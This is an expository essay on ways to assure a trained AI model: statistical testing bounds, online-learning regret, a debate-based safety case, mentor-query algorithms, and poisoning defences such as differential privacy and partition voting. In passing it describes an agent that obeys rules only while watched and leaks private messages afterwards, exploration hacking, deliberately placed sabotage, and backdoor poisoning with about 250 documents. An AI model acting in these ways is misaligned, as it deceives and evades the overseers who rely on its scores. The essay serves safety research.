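# Two ways to assure a trained AI model: bounds that hold for any learner, and simulation of its training

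## What an overseer has to establish about a trained model

AI models get their behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on a set of examples. No engineer writes this behaviour down, so a developer needs some other reason to trust the model before using it. The overseer is whoever must decide whether the trained model can be deployed. This could be a safety team inside the company, an outside auditor, a regulator, or automated checks acting for one of them.

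An overseer can assure a model in two ways. One is to take a few facts about how the developer trains and uses the model, and prove a limit on error or harm for every training procedure that fits those facts. The other is to work out what one training run produces, by repeating it, training a similar model, or forecasting from the data. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) traces the mathematics of the proofs to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and to Leslie Valiant in 1984. Most attempts to predict individual training runs of language models date from the last few years.

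### A coding agent with a limit on harm

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model that can already write and run code, training it further on 100,000 examples of software tasks. It plans to give the resulting coding agent 1,000,000 tasks. On each task the agent either does something harmful, such as deleting a customer's data or leaving a password in a public file, or it doesn't. The overseer wants the agent to do something harmful on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks.

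A limit of 1 harmful action in 10,000 tasks still allows about 100 over a million tasks. Whether 100 is tolerable depends on how much damage each one can do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of a low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage before the developer retrains the system. The paper considers an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, after which the data centre resets. A coding agent with write access to a bank's payment system is in a far higher-stakes setting, where 1 in 10,000 would probably be the wrong requirement.

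A rate also leaves out how the harm clusters. The agent might do damage every time a task involves one obscure database. If such tasks make up 1 in 20,000, it would cause about 50 harmful actions in a million tasks, well within the limit, but the people who use that database would be harmed every time.

### Training as a map from data to a model

Training can be treated as a function. Valle-Pérez and Louis define a learning algorithm as a map from a training set to a rule that assigns outputs to inputs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, add a final measurement, so their function takes a choice of data, runs the training algorithm on it, and returns a number that describes the trained model. For the coding agent, the training data are the 100,000 examples, training produces a set of weights, and the final number is the share of the million tasks on which those weights lead to harm.

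The same dataset can produce different models, because training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of new weights and the order in which examples arrive. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs. Ilyas and Engstrom instead hold the random choices fixed, so that the same data always give the same model. The map therefore needs three inputs: the data, the recipe (architecture, optimiser and settings) and the random seed that determines the random choices. The learner is everything in this procedure except the data.

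An overseer needs to distinguish what a training recipe tends to produce from what this particular run produced. The two can differ, and the company will deploy only one model.

### What a training score leaves open

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the name "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" to the belief that a model does what it was trained to do, and argues that this assumption fails in all realistic settings. The network may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error). The search may stop before it reaches the best solution available (optimisation error). The training data are only a finite sample of the situations the model will meet (estimation error). A good training score is some evidence that approximation and optimisation went well, but much weaker evidence about estimation error, because it comes from the same finite sample.

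Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how wide that gap can be with a counting exercise. Suppose a function assigns to each number from 0 to 18 another number from 0 to 18, and we know only that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these three values, and they split evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, because a function that returns its input fits the known values. The remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits them, and it sends 0 to 9.

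The preference for the simpler function is an inductive bias, a leaning that the learner brings to the data. A learner without such a bias cannot get one from a record of past successes. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of learning problems and find that every possibility for the next problem is still equally common after the earlier ones have been solved.

Real learners have strong inductive biases, without which language models would not work, but those biases can still produce unwanted behavior. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B, as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the reverse. The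 researchers then ran reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on A questions alone. An overseer who watched only the training score would have seen accuracy improve steadily from 0.40 to 0.63. On identical questions labeled B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero because the model had learned to be Alice every time.

Barzdukas and colleagues built their model to fail in this way, so their result shows that the pattern is possible but not how common it is. Ordinary fine-tuning produces less dramatic gaps. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), the same fine-tuned checkpoints of OPT 30B, an older open model, scored 86.0% on one language test and 49.7% on another.

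An agent might also follow a rule only when it expects someone to score the episode, a problem that more varied training data might not fix. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) compares such an agent with one that always follows the rule. Its example is an email agent ordered never to disclose private messages. The agent obeys while reviewers read its traffic, but once the review stops, it leaks a few messages to rescue a stalled negotiation. If both agents behave identically in every scored episode, they receive the same scores, and training makes the same updates from those scores. If the developer disguises some scored episodes as unscored, those episodes are still scored, so they only add to the cases in which the two agents behave identically.

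The argument holds almost by definition, and it does not show that training produces the conditional kind of agent.

Baum and colleagues don't take a position on that question. A bias towards simple solutions would favour the agent that always complies, because it never has to work out whether anyone is watching. A bias towards reusing abilities the model already has would favour the other agent.

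Testing the finished model from outside has a similar limitation if the developer plans to keep training it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a fixed model's inputs and outputs cannot distinguish models that stay aligned after an update from models that turn harmful after one more training step.

### Two kinds of argument

The overseer needs something besides the training score to infer how the model will behave on unseen cases. The two strategies differ in what they use to make this inference.

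A learner-agnostic bound is a limit on harm or error, with a proof that the limit holds for every learner that satisfies a short list of premises. The premises are structural facts, meaning properties of the training or deployment set-up that the overseer can know without predicting what the model will learn. Two examples are random selection of tasks for review and a cap on how far one training example can move the weights. If the premises are true of the coding agent, the limit applies whatever the agent has learned, including a habit nobody thought to look for. The proof does not support the limit if any premise is false. A true bound can also be too loose to be useful, such as a bound showing that the agent causes harm on at most 100% of tasks.

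A simulation is any method that predicts the trained model by reproducing or approximating its training. It needs an accurate account of one training run, but it can make specific predictions. The company might train a smaller model on the same 100,000 examples and find that it starts to leave passwords in public files, which they would not have learned from a general theorem. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) motivates this approach by arguing that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so predicting their results requires understanding how data shape a model's internal structure. The paper also considers the objection that this understanding may be unnecessary or unattainable.

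Both strategies fall on one scale, which runs from assuming nothing about the learner to reproducing its every step. At one end, the overseer ignores where the model came from and tests it on fresh random tasks. Next are what Valle-Pérez and Louis call algorithm-independent bounds, which assume only that the learner returns some function from a known class, such as everything a network of a given design can compute. Algorithm-dependent bounds also assume something about the procedure, for example that its output does not depend strongly on the training set. In the extreme case, the assumptions describe a single algorithm, though Valle-Pérez and Louis note that proofs about one algorithm nearly always use only some of its properties, and so often apply to others as well.

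The arguments beyond this point on the scale are predictions about a particular case. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI system reads a dataset before training and estimates the probability that fine-tuning on it will increase a given kind of misbehaviour. Other researchers train a model organism, a model built to show a suspected failure, and study it in place of the real one. Ilyas and Engstrom calculate how the finished model would have differed without some of its training examples, taking every step of the run into account. Exact replay is at the far end of the scale, and it repeats the recorded training steps to check that they produce the recorded weights.

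The approaches between the two extremes are only roughly ordered, and being further along does not make an approach better. Replaying the coding agent's training perfectly would only produce the same agent, and the overseer would know no more than before about how it behaves on the million tasks.

Many researchers use both kinds of argument. Buhl and colleagues, for example, sketch a hypothetical safety case that argues mostly from premises. A developer would train an agent through debates in which a second AI system attacks its answers, and would then have to defend four claims: training has come close to the best play for both sides, best play implies a low error rate, the rate stays low during deployment because training continues, and the setting can tolerate errors at that rate. The first claim fails if the agent avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them,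 and whether that happens depends on how the learner behaves. Buhl and colleagues suggest ruling this out partly through studies of model organisms, so a simulation would support one premise of a bound.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) combines them differently. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers describes a plan to monitor training, record the structure that forms in the weights, and use that record to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if no test has produced such a failure. The plan depends on tools that ARC has not built yet.

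### Worst cases, random samples and confidence

A learner-agnostic bound is a worst case over learners, so it must hold for every procedure that meets its premises. The quantity it limits can still be an average, such as the rate of 1 in 10,000 across all tasks in the coding example. The agent that fails on every task with the obscure database would satisfy a worst-case bound on average harm. Buhl and colleagues make this distinction between low-stakes alignment, which concerns an average over many actions, and high-stakes alignment, which has to cover the few worst ones.

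Most bounds also assume independent sampling, meaning that every example comes from the same source and no draw affects another. This assumption lets a bound avoid the problem in the counting exercise with the 19 numbers. Valle-Pérez and Louis explain that without any assumption about the source, nobody can guarantee in advance that a learner will have a small error, but it may still be possible to guarantee a small gap between its error on the training examples and its error on new ones from the same source. An overseer who arrives after training already knows the training error, so they only need to bound the gap.

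The assumption of random sampling fits real work poorly. Customers send the coding agent batches of nearly identical tasks, a new version of a programming language changes what they ask for, and the agent's own edits change the code it works on later. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani work in online learning, where guarantees don't require random sampling and hold for arbitrary sequences of data. Many of those guarantees concern regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed alternative in hindsight, so a learner can have low regret when every alternative is bad.

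Even with random sampling, the overseer must decide which population a test result describes. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the wider figure are more uncertain because they must allow for chance in which questions the benchmark included. The coding agent's limit concerns the wider figure, because the million tasks are not the test set.

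A confidence level accounts for luck in the sample. A bound typically holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the chance, at most, that an unusual sample makes it fail. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines a 95% confidence interval as one that should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The 95% is how often the method succeeds, not the chance that this particular agent is safe.

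Small samples give very little confidence about rare harm. ARC's researcher warns against concluding that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. A coding agent at the limit of 1 harmful task in 10,000 would complete 100 random tasks without harm 99% of the time, and an agent ten times over the limit would do so 90% of the time. Even an agent that causes harm on 1 task in 100 would do so more than a third of the time. A larger sample solves this problem, provided that the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work.

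## Bounds from testing and repeated correction

### Testing a frozen agent

Suppose the company freezes the coding agent's weights, and the overseer draws n tasks at random from the work the agent will do and checks every result for harm. If the agent does harm on a share p of tasks, it completes all n without harm with probability (1 − p)^n, which is approximately e^(−np) when p is small. For the overseer to have at most a 5% chance of approving an agent whose failure rate exceeds the limit, this probability must be at most 0.05 when p equals the limit, so np must be at least ln 20, or about 3. Zero failures in n independent trials therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the overseer needs 29,956 clean tests, unless predictions of the agent's behaviour allow a smaller sample.

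Medicine has used this calculation, called the "rule of 3", for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug-safety staff to apply it when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and finds that current benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 answers, none of them harmful, so AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. But if a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, the upper limit on its harm rate is still about 0.57%, which is 57 times the coding agent's limit.

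The derivation doesn't depend on how the company trained the agent, how large it is or what it has learned. It relies entirely on how the tasks are sampled. Kaur's three conditions for a test are enough trials, inputs that represent deployment, and results that carry over beyond the particular prompts in the test. Drawing tasks at random from the real stream makes the test representative of deployment, provided the stream stays the same and the agent behaves the same way when someone is testing it. A hand-written benchmark doesn't guarantee this. The limit also covers only the harm that reviewers notice. If they catch half of the harmful results, 30,000 reviews that find no harm put the rate of noticed harm below 1 in 10,000 and the rate of actual harm below 1 in 5,000.

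An independent trial here means a new task and a new run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce safe answers many times and then a harmful one. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures under repeated runs of fixed prompts in every configuration tested, and concludes that running each prompt once or a few times underestimates the risk. This is true for any single prompt, since a few runs will usually miss a rare failure. But for estimating the average over all tasks, one run on each of 30,000 new tasks is a good use of 30,000 runs, because each run samples both the task and the model's random choices. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports running 90 prompts about 100 times each on every model. Those 9,000 runs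 describe the 90 prompts well, but an overseer would be wrong to use n = 9,000 in the 3/n rule, because runs that repeat a prompt are not independent trials.

A test that allows no failures often rejects agents whose true failure rate is below the limit. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, completes 30,000 tasks without harm only 22% of the time. Even an agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 fails the test about a quarter of the time. The overseer can decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, but this raises the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, so the test needs about 47,000 tasks. The agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 then passes 92% of the time.

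Testing becomes impractical for much rarer harms. Showing that a harm rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million clean tests. Kaur assumes at most 100,000 trials and sets a fairly weak standard, which is that a clean result should at least double the odds that the model's harm rate is half the rate in question rather than the full rate. Even this standard can be met only for harms that occur more than about 1.4 times in 100,000 trials. For rarer harms, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

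### Choosing among checkpoints

Passing the test is weaker evidence if the overseer also uses the test to pick the agent. Training usually produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages. Suppose the overseer runs 100 of them on the same 30,000 tasks and chooses one with no failures. If all 100 have failure rates just over the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be over 99%.

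The union bound fixes this. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. The chance that some checkpoint over the limit passes n tests is therefore at most 100 × e^(−np). To keep this below 5%, np has to be at least ln 2,000, or about 7.6, which means about 76,000 tasks. The rule holds however closely the checkpoints resemble one another, so the overseer can give all of them the same 76,000 tasks. The number also grows slowly: 1,000 checkpoints need about 99,000 tasks, and a million would need about 168,000. (The number of runs grows much faster, since every checkpoint has to do every task.)

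This only works if the test tasks had no influence on the list of candidates. If a developer reads the failures, trains the agent on them and repeats the same test, the test tasks have influenced the new agent. One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each candidate passed, and to stop at the first one that does. The list then consists of the original agent, the agent the developer would build after one failure, the agent they would build after two, and so on, and it doesn't depend on the test tasks. The 76,000-task test still gives the same guarantee for up to 100 attempts. If the developer can see which tasks the agent failed, the number of agents they might build next is enormous, and the overseer should probably draw new tasks.

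### Correcting the agent as it works

A test result goes out of date when the work changes or the company updates the agent. The alternative is to keep scoring and correcting the system throughout the million tasks, and to use online learning theory to bound its regret. One standard regret bound is for Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997.

Suppose the company has N = 1,000 candidate agents, which can be any models. Hedge starts by giving each a weight of 1. For every task, it picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The company then works out the loss, between 0 and 1, that each candidate would have caused on that task, and Hedge multiplies that candidate's weight by e^(−η × loss). The number η controls how quickly losses reduce the weights.

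The proof follows the sum of the weights. Let L\* be the total loss of the best candidate in hindsight, and L the expected total loss of Hedge. After T tasks the best candidate alone has weight e^(−ηL\*), so the sum is at least that. A standard inequality for bounded quantities, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that the sum is also at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

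L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound on regret is then √(T ln N / 2). With a million tasks and 1,000 candidates, the bound is about 1,860 units of loss.

If one unit of regret is one harmful action, Hedge's expected number of harmful actions is at most about 1,860 more than that of the best of the thousand candidates, even if somebody chooses the tasks to cause trouble. This is a strong guarantee given its few assumptions, but it's much too weak for the coding agent, which is allowed only 100 harmful actions in all. The bound on average regret per task shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so it would reach 1 in 10,000 only after about 345 million tasks, and the best candidate would also have to be harmless.

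A stronger premise gives a much tighter bound. Suppose each task is a choice between two actions, and at least one candidate never chooses a harmful one. The company can then follow the majority and discard every candidate that votes for a harmful action. Each harmful majority vote eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so a system that starts with 1,000 candidates can take at most nine harmful actions, however long it runs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form of this premise, called realizability, because the usual √T bounds are too weak for its proof.

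Scoring all 1,000 candidates on every task would take a lot of work. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can instead get feedback on a random sample of tasks, though with a larger regret bound. If an algorithm has regret of at most R(k) over k tasks with full feedback, a version that gets feedback on about k tasks out of T has regret of at most (T/k) × R(k). For the coding agent, scoring the candidates on only 10,000 of the million tasks would raise Hedge's bound from 1,860 to about 18,600.

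### The low-stakes argument

Hedge chooses among finished candidates, whereas a real company would more likely keep training one model. Christiano's argument about low-stakes settings covers this case using two numbers. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision can change the total value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well from the next decision onwards. The second, k, is the delay before correction, meaning that the developer can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. The goal, which Buhl and colleagues adopt, is a total value over T decisions within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

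This comes from comparing cases in which an aligned system takes over after the first decision, after the second, and so on. Moving the takeover back by one step changes just one decision, so the total shortfall is the sum of T single-decision shortfalls, none larger than ρ. If training uses these shortfalls as its loss, and the training method has a square-root regret bound, the total grows like √T instead of T. If the tasks change without warning, the agent may do badly for a while, but the new tasks become training data, and the bound already includes the shortfall while it adapts.

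The premise that stakes are low is demanding. It requires that no system can corrupt its own training, or take resources out of human hands, in less time than a correction takes. Even low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and points out that things could still go badly wrong if people understood none of the steps.

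The formula can also be vacuous for a long time. If the loss from each decision is at most ρ, the total loss from T decisions can't exceed ρT. Leaving the constant aside, ρk√T is smaller than ρT only when T is greater than k². If the coding agent does 10,000 tasks between corrections, k² is 100 million, and the bound excludes nothing during the whole million tasks. With a correction every 100 tasks, the bound becomes informative after the first 10,000, but at the end of the million it still allows a tenth of the maximum possible loss. Even with a correction after every task, the bound on the average loss would fall to 1/10,000 of ρ only at 100 million tasks.

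The dependence on k may be pessimistic. A company could rotate among k separate copies of the agent, so that each copy gets its correction before its next turn. If every copy has a square-root bound over its own T/k tasks, the total bound is ρ√(kT), which is informative once T exceeds k. But each copy would learn from only one task in k, which seems a poor way to train a capable agent.

Christiano acknowledges a more basic gap. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, has a √T regret bound when the loss is convex, which roughly means that it forms a single bowl with no other valleys to get stuck in. Neural network losses aren't convex, and researchers can usually prove little about training them. Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold in practice. When training misses the best solution, this limits the aligned model as well as the misaligned one, so it makes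 sense to compare against the best model that training can actually find. Any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that is most of what the regret bound requires. Christiano also knew of no experiments that clearly contradicted the theory.

I'd call these good reasons to try the approach, but they make it a different sort of argument.

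This is because what training can easily find depends on training dynamics, the path by which the weights change, and the overseer can't determine it from the set-up as they can ρ and k. For a neural network, then, the bound depends on a claim about the learner that needs separate evidence.

### The debate safety case

The low-stakes argument also assumes that the company can score each decision correctly, which is doubtful when an agent's work is too complicated for its reviewers. Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, propose to get the scores from debates. In the protocol they would use, one model (the prover) breaks its answer into smaller claims and another (the estimator) assigns a probability to each. A simulated human judge settles the smallest claims.

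The first of the safety case's four claims is that training brings the models close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could gain much by playing differently. The second is that at any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. The third is that during deployment, where every action goes through a debate, retraining on the results keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher figure, ε. The fourth is that the setting can tolerate an error rate of ε.

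The bound on mistakes at equilibrium comes from a comparison with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers with a tiny fraction of the resources. It would fail if a debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues believe their protocol avoids this, but only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer, and they offer no evidence yet that this condition holds. They also need judges without large systematic biases.

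With imperfect scores, the regret bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The added term, ρε′T, grows with every task no matter how often the company retrains, because the mistakes are in the scores. Over a million tasks, it comes to 100ρ if ε′ is 1 in 10,000 and to 10,000ρ if ε′ is 1 in 100.

For the claim about outcomes, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, including that the agent places them where they do the most damage. They ask how many bad actions, Z, it would take to sabotage a piece of research, and whether the agent could fit that many into one run before the data centre resets. An agent that takes n actions with an average error rate of ε makes nε errors on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of Z or more errors is at most nε/Z, whatever their pattern. With 1,000 actions, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a Z of 10, that is 1%. The hard parts are justifying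 a value for Z and ensuring that sabotage can't accumulate across runs.

The claim about equilibrium depends most on the learner, because the debaters might hold back good strategies during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. A critic could, for example, never raise a certain kind of objection. The reward would level off just as it does when training has gone well, so a flat training curve can't rule this out. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up substantial reward. Their suggestions include continuing to train the estimator against a fixed prover to see whether the prover's reward drops, and training a separate model to predict how much further exploration would gain. They say that they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and that the safety case as a whole isn't strong with current techniques.

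This approach also doesn't extend to high-stakes settings. If one action can do unacceptable harm, retraining afterwards is too late, and an error rate above zero doesn't provide enough assurance.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Irreversible harm can't be corrected afterward, so the risk per task has to be very low. If each of a million tasks carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of completing them all without one would be about e^(−100), or effectively zero. A 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe would require a risk of about 1 in 100 million per task. Ordinary online learning can't achieve this, because it finds out which actions are bad by taking them.

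*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's payoff on each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the agent's. A useful algorithm should bring regret towards zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while asking for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

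In general, no algorithm can both ask rarely and keep its regret low. Plaut and colleagues show this by dividing the possible inputs into many small sections, with the safe action in each section unrelated to the safe action in the others. An agent that rarely asks has no information about most sections, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses compound. In the worst case its regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

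The positive result needs more premises. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough, in a technical sense, for ordinary online learning to be possible. The mentor's advice must also generalise locally, meaning that using the advice for one situation in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. The algorithm then runs a version of Hedge, but asks for help whenever Hedge proposes an action that the mentor has never recommended in a nearby situation. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes down, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

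The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million tasks with one dimension, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With ten dimensions, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks roughly 720,000 questions. Language models typically represent a situation with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would be of little use to the coding agent unless far fewer were enough to describe it.

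The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also do useful work, in an environment that never resets. The proof uses reductions, so the algorithm can use any learner that meets the stated regret conditions. The number of questions still grows only barely slower than T when n is large. The algorithm must also compute distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting the agent with existing examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

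*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does not use distances. It keeps a list of hypotheses about how a human demonstrator acts, weighted by how well each fits the demonstrator's past choices. The probability that it takes an action is the lowest that any of the leading hypotheses assigns to that action. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the imitator takes the actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it defers to the demonstrator. It therefore defers more often when the leading hypotheses disagree.

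Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks questions less often over time and that, with high probability, events that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. They assume that the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which they admit is often unrealistic. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit.

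The proved limit is far from this figure. It applies to the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking. That sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, but with the example's settings the theorem's limit is more than 10^44. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the algorithm did well in the example.

Christiano raised a related objection in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduces the imitation result. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses, and each wrong one first disagrees with the truth at a different time. The imitator may then have to query the demonstrator N times. If the true hypothesis has a tiny prior probability, N is astronomically large. Cohen agreed that the bound can be no better than this, but thought the case far-fetched, since most wrong hypotheses would mispredict ordinary data and be ruled out early.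 Another participant sketched an algorithm for which the number of queries depends mainly on the total prior probability of the treacherous hypotheses divided by the prior probability of the true one. Christiano accepted the sketch for deterministic demonstrators, but thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more.

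## Bounds from the design of training and from checked outputs

Testing and correction work with whatever learner the company already has. The company can also redesign training so that a useful premise is true by construction, or it can ignore training and accept only outputs that pass a check.

### Limiting the influence of one record

If somebody has slipped harmful examples into the coding agent's 100,000 training examples, differential privacy limits their effect on the trained model. Computer scientists developed it to protect the people whose details appear in a dataset. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. In privacy work, the outcome might be a model that reveals a customer's details, but the definition covers any outcome, so the overseer can apply it to a model that exceeds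 the harm limit.

The same guarantee covers groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. Each added bad record multiplies the probability of a bad model by at most e^ε, so k bad records multiply it by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, ten bad records can make a bad model at most 2.7 times as likely. If clean data would produce a bad model once in 1,000 runs, the tampered data would do so at most 2.7 times in 1,000. With 70 bad records, the bound on this probability exceeds 1 and no longer excludes anything. With 250, the factor is e^25, or about 7 × 10^10.

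*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others, found that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 250 records would require an ε of 0.004.

The usual way to get a small ε is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes how each example would move the weights, shrinks any movement longer than a fixed length, adds the movements together, and adds enough random noise to mask any single one. ε depends on the fixed length, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the data used in each step. It doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on anything the model learns, so an overseer who trusts the training code can calculate it before the run starts. A smaller ε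 requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

In practice, DP-SGD meets a slightly weaker definition of differential privacy. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives it as P(B) ≤ e^ε P′(B) + δ, where P and P′ are the probabilities of an outcome B under two neighbouring datasets and δ is a small allowance. If the datasets differ in ten records and ε = 0.1, the allowance grows to about 16δ. A single pair of ε and δ describes the privacy of the training incompletely, so the paper computes the smallest valid δ for every ε and gets tighter guarantees. Adding noise to the model's inputs as well can extend the guarantees to an attacker who alters both the training data and the input at the time of use. The paper's experiments use two datasets of small images, a very different setting from a coding agent.

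Measured protection can be far stronger than the e^(kε) bound guarantees. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing how defences interact, reports an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. With 67 poisoned records, the attack worked 98.9% of the time on an ordinary model, 2.0% on a private one with ε = 1, and 3.6% on a private one with ε = 8. The formula allows a factor of about 10^29 at ε = 1 and more than 10^232 at ε = 8, so it doesn't predict the protection or how little the choice of ε mattered. With 673 records, the attack worked about half the time on the private models. With 3,367, it worked at least 97% of the time, because that many records pushing in the same direction can have a large combined effect even when each has little influence.

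The 2.0% is for one attack, though, and a cleverer attacker might do better against the same defence. The bound is so loose partly because it covers every attacker.

Even a tight privacy bound only compares the tampered run with a clean one, so the overseer needs some other reason to think the clean run would have gone well. If all 100,000 examples come from contractors with the same bad habit, such as leaving passwords in public files, limiting each example's influence does not stop the model from learning the habit.

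### Voting among separately trained models

A different design replaces the exponential with a vote count. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every answer. Each record belongs to a single part, so adding or removing a record can change at most one vote.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 models vote for one answer, 200 for another, and the rest for various others. One altered model can narrow the 500-vote gap by at most two, by switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up. Adding or removing up to about 250 records therefore can't change the answer. Replacing a record counts as a removal and an addition, which may affect two models, so the guarantee covers only about 125 replacements.

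The guarantee applies in both directions, so an overseer who has only the tampered dataset can use it. If the models trained on that dataset vote 700 to 200 for an answer, and an attacker added at most about 250 records, then models trained on the clean data would have chosen the same answer. The guarantee also covers inputs that contain a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data, since the vote protects only against changes to the training data.

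The proof needs no theory of neural networks, but it does require that each record be assigned to a part by a rule that depends only on that record. If the company assigned records to parts in turn, deleting the first one would move all the others to different parts and could change every model. Training must also be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi make it deterministic by sorting the records and fixing the random seed for each part.

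The drawback is that each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. The last column shows how many additions or removals the method can withstand with at least half of the test images still classified correctly and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Training images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
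|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
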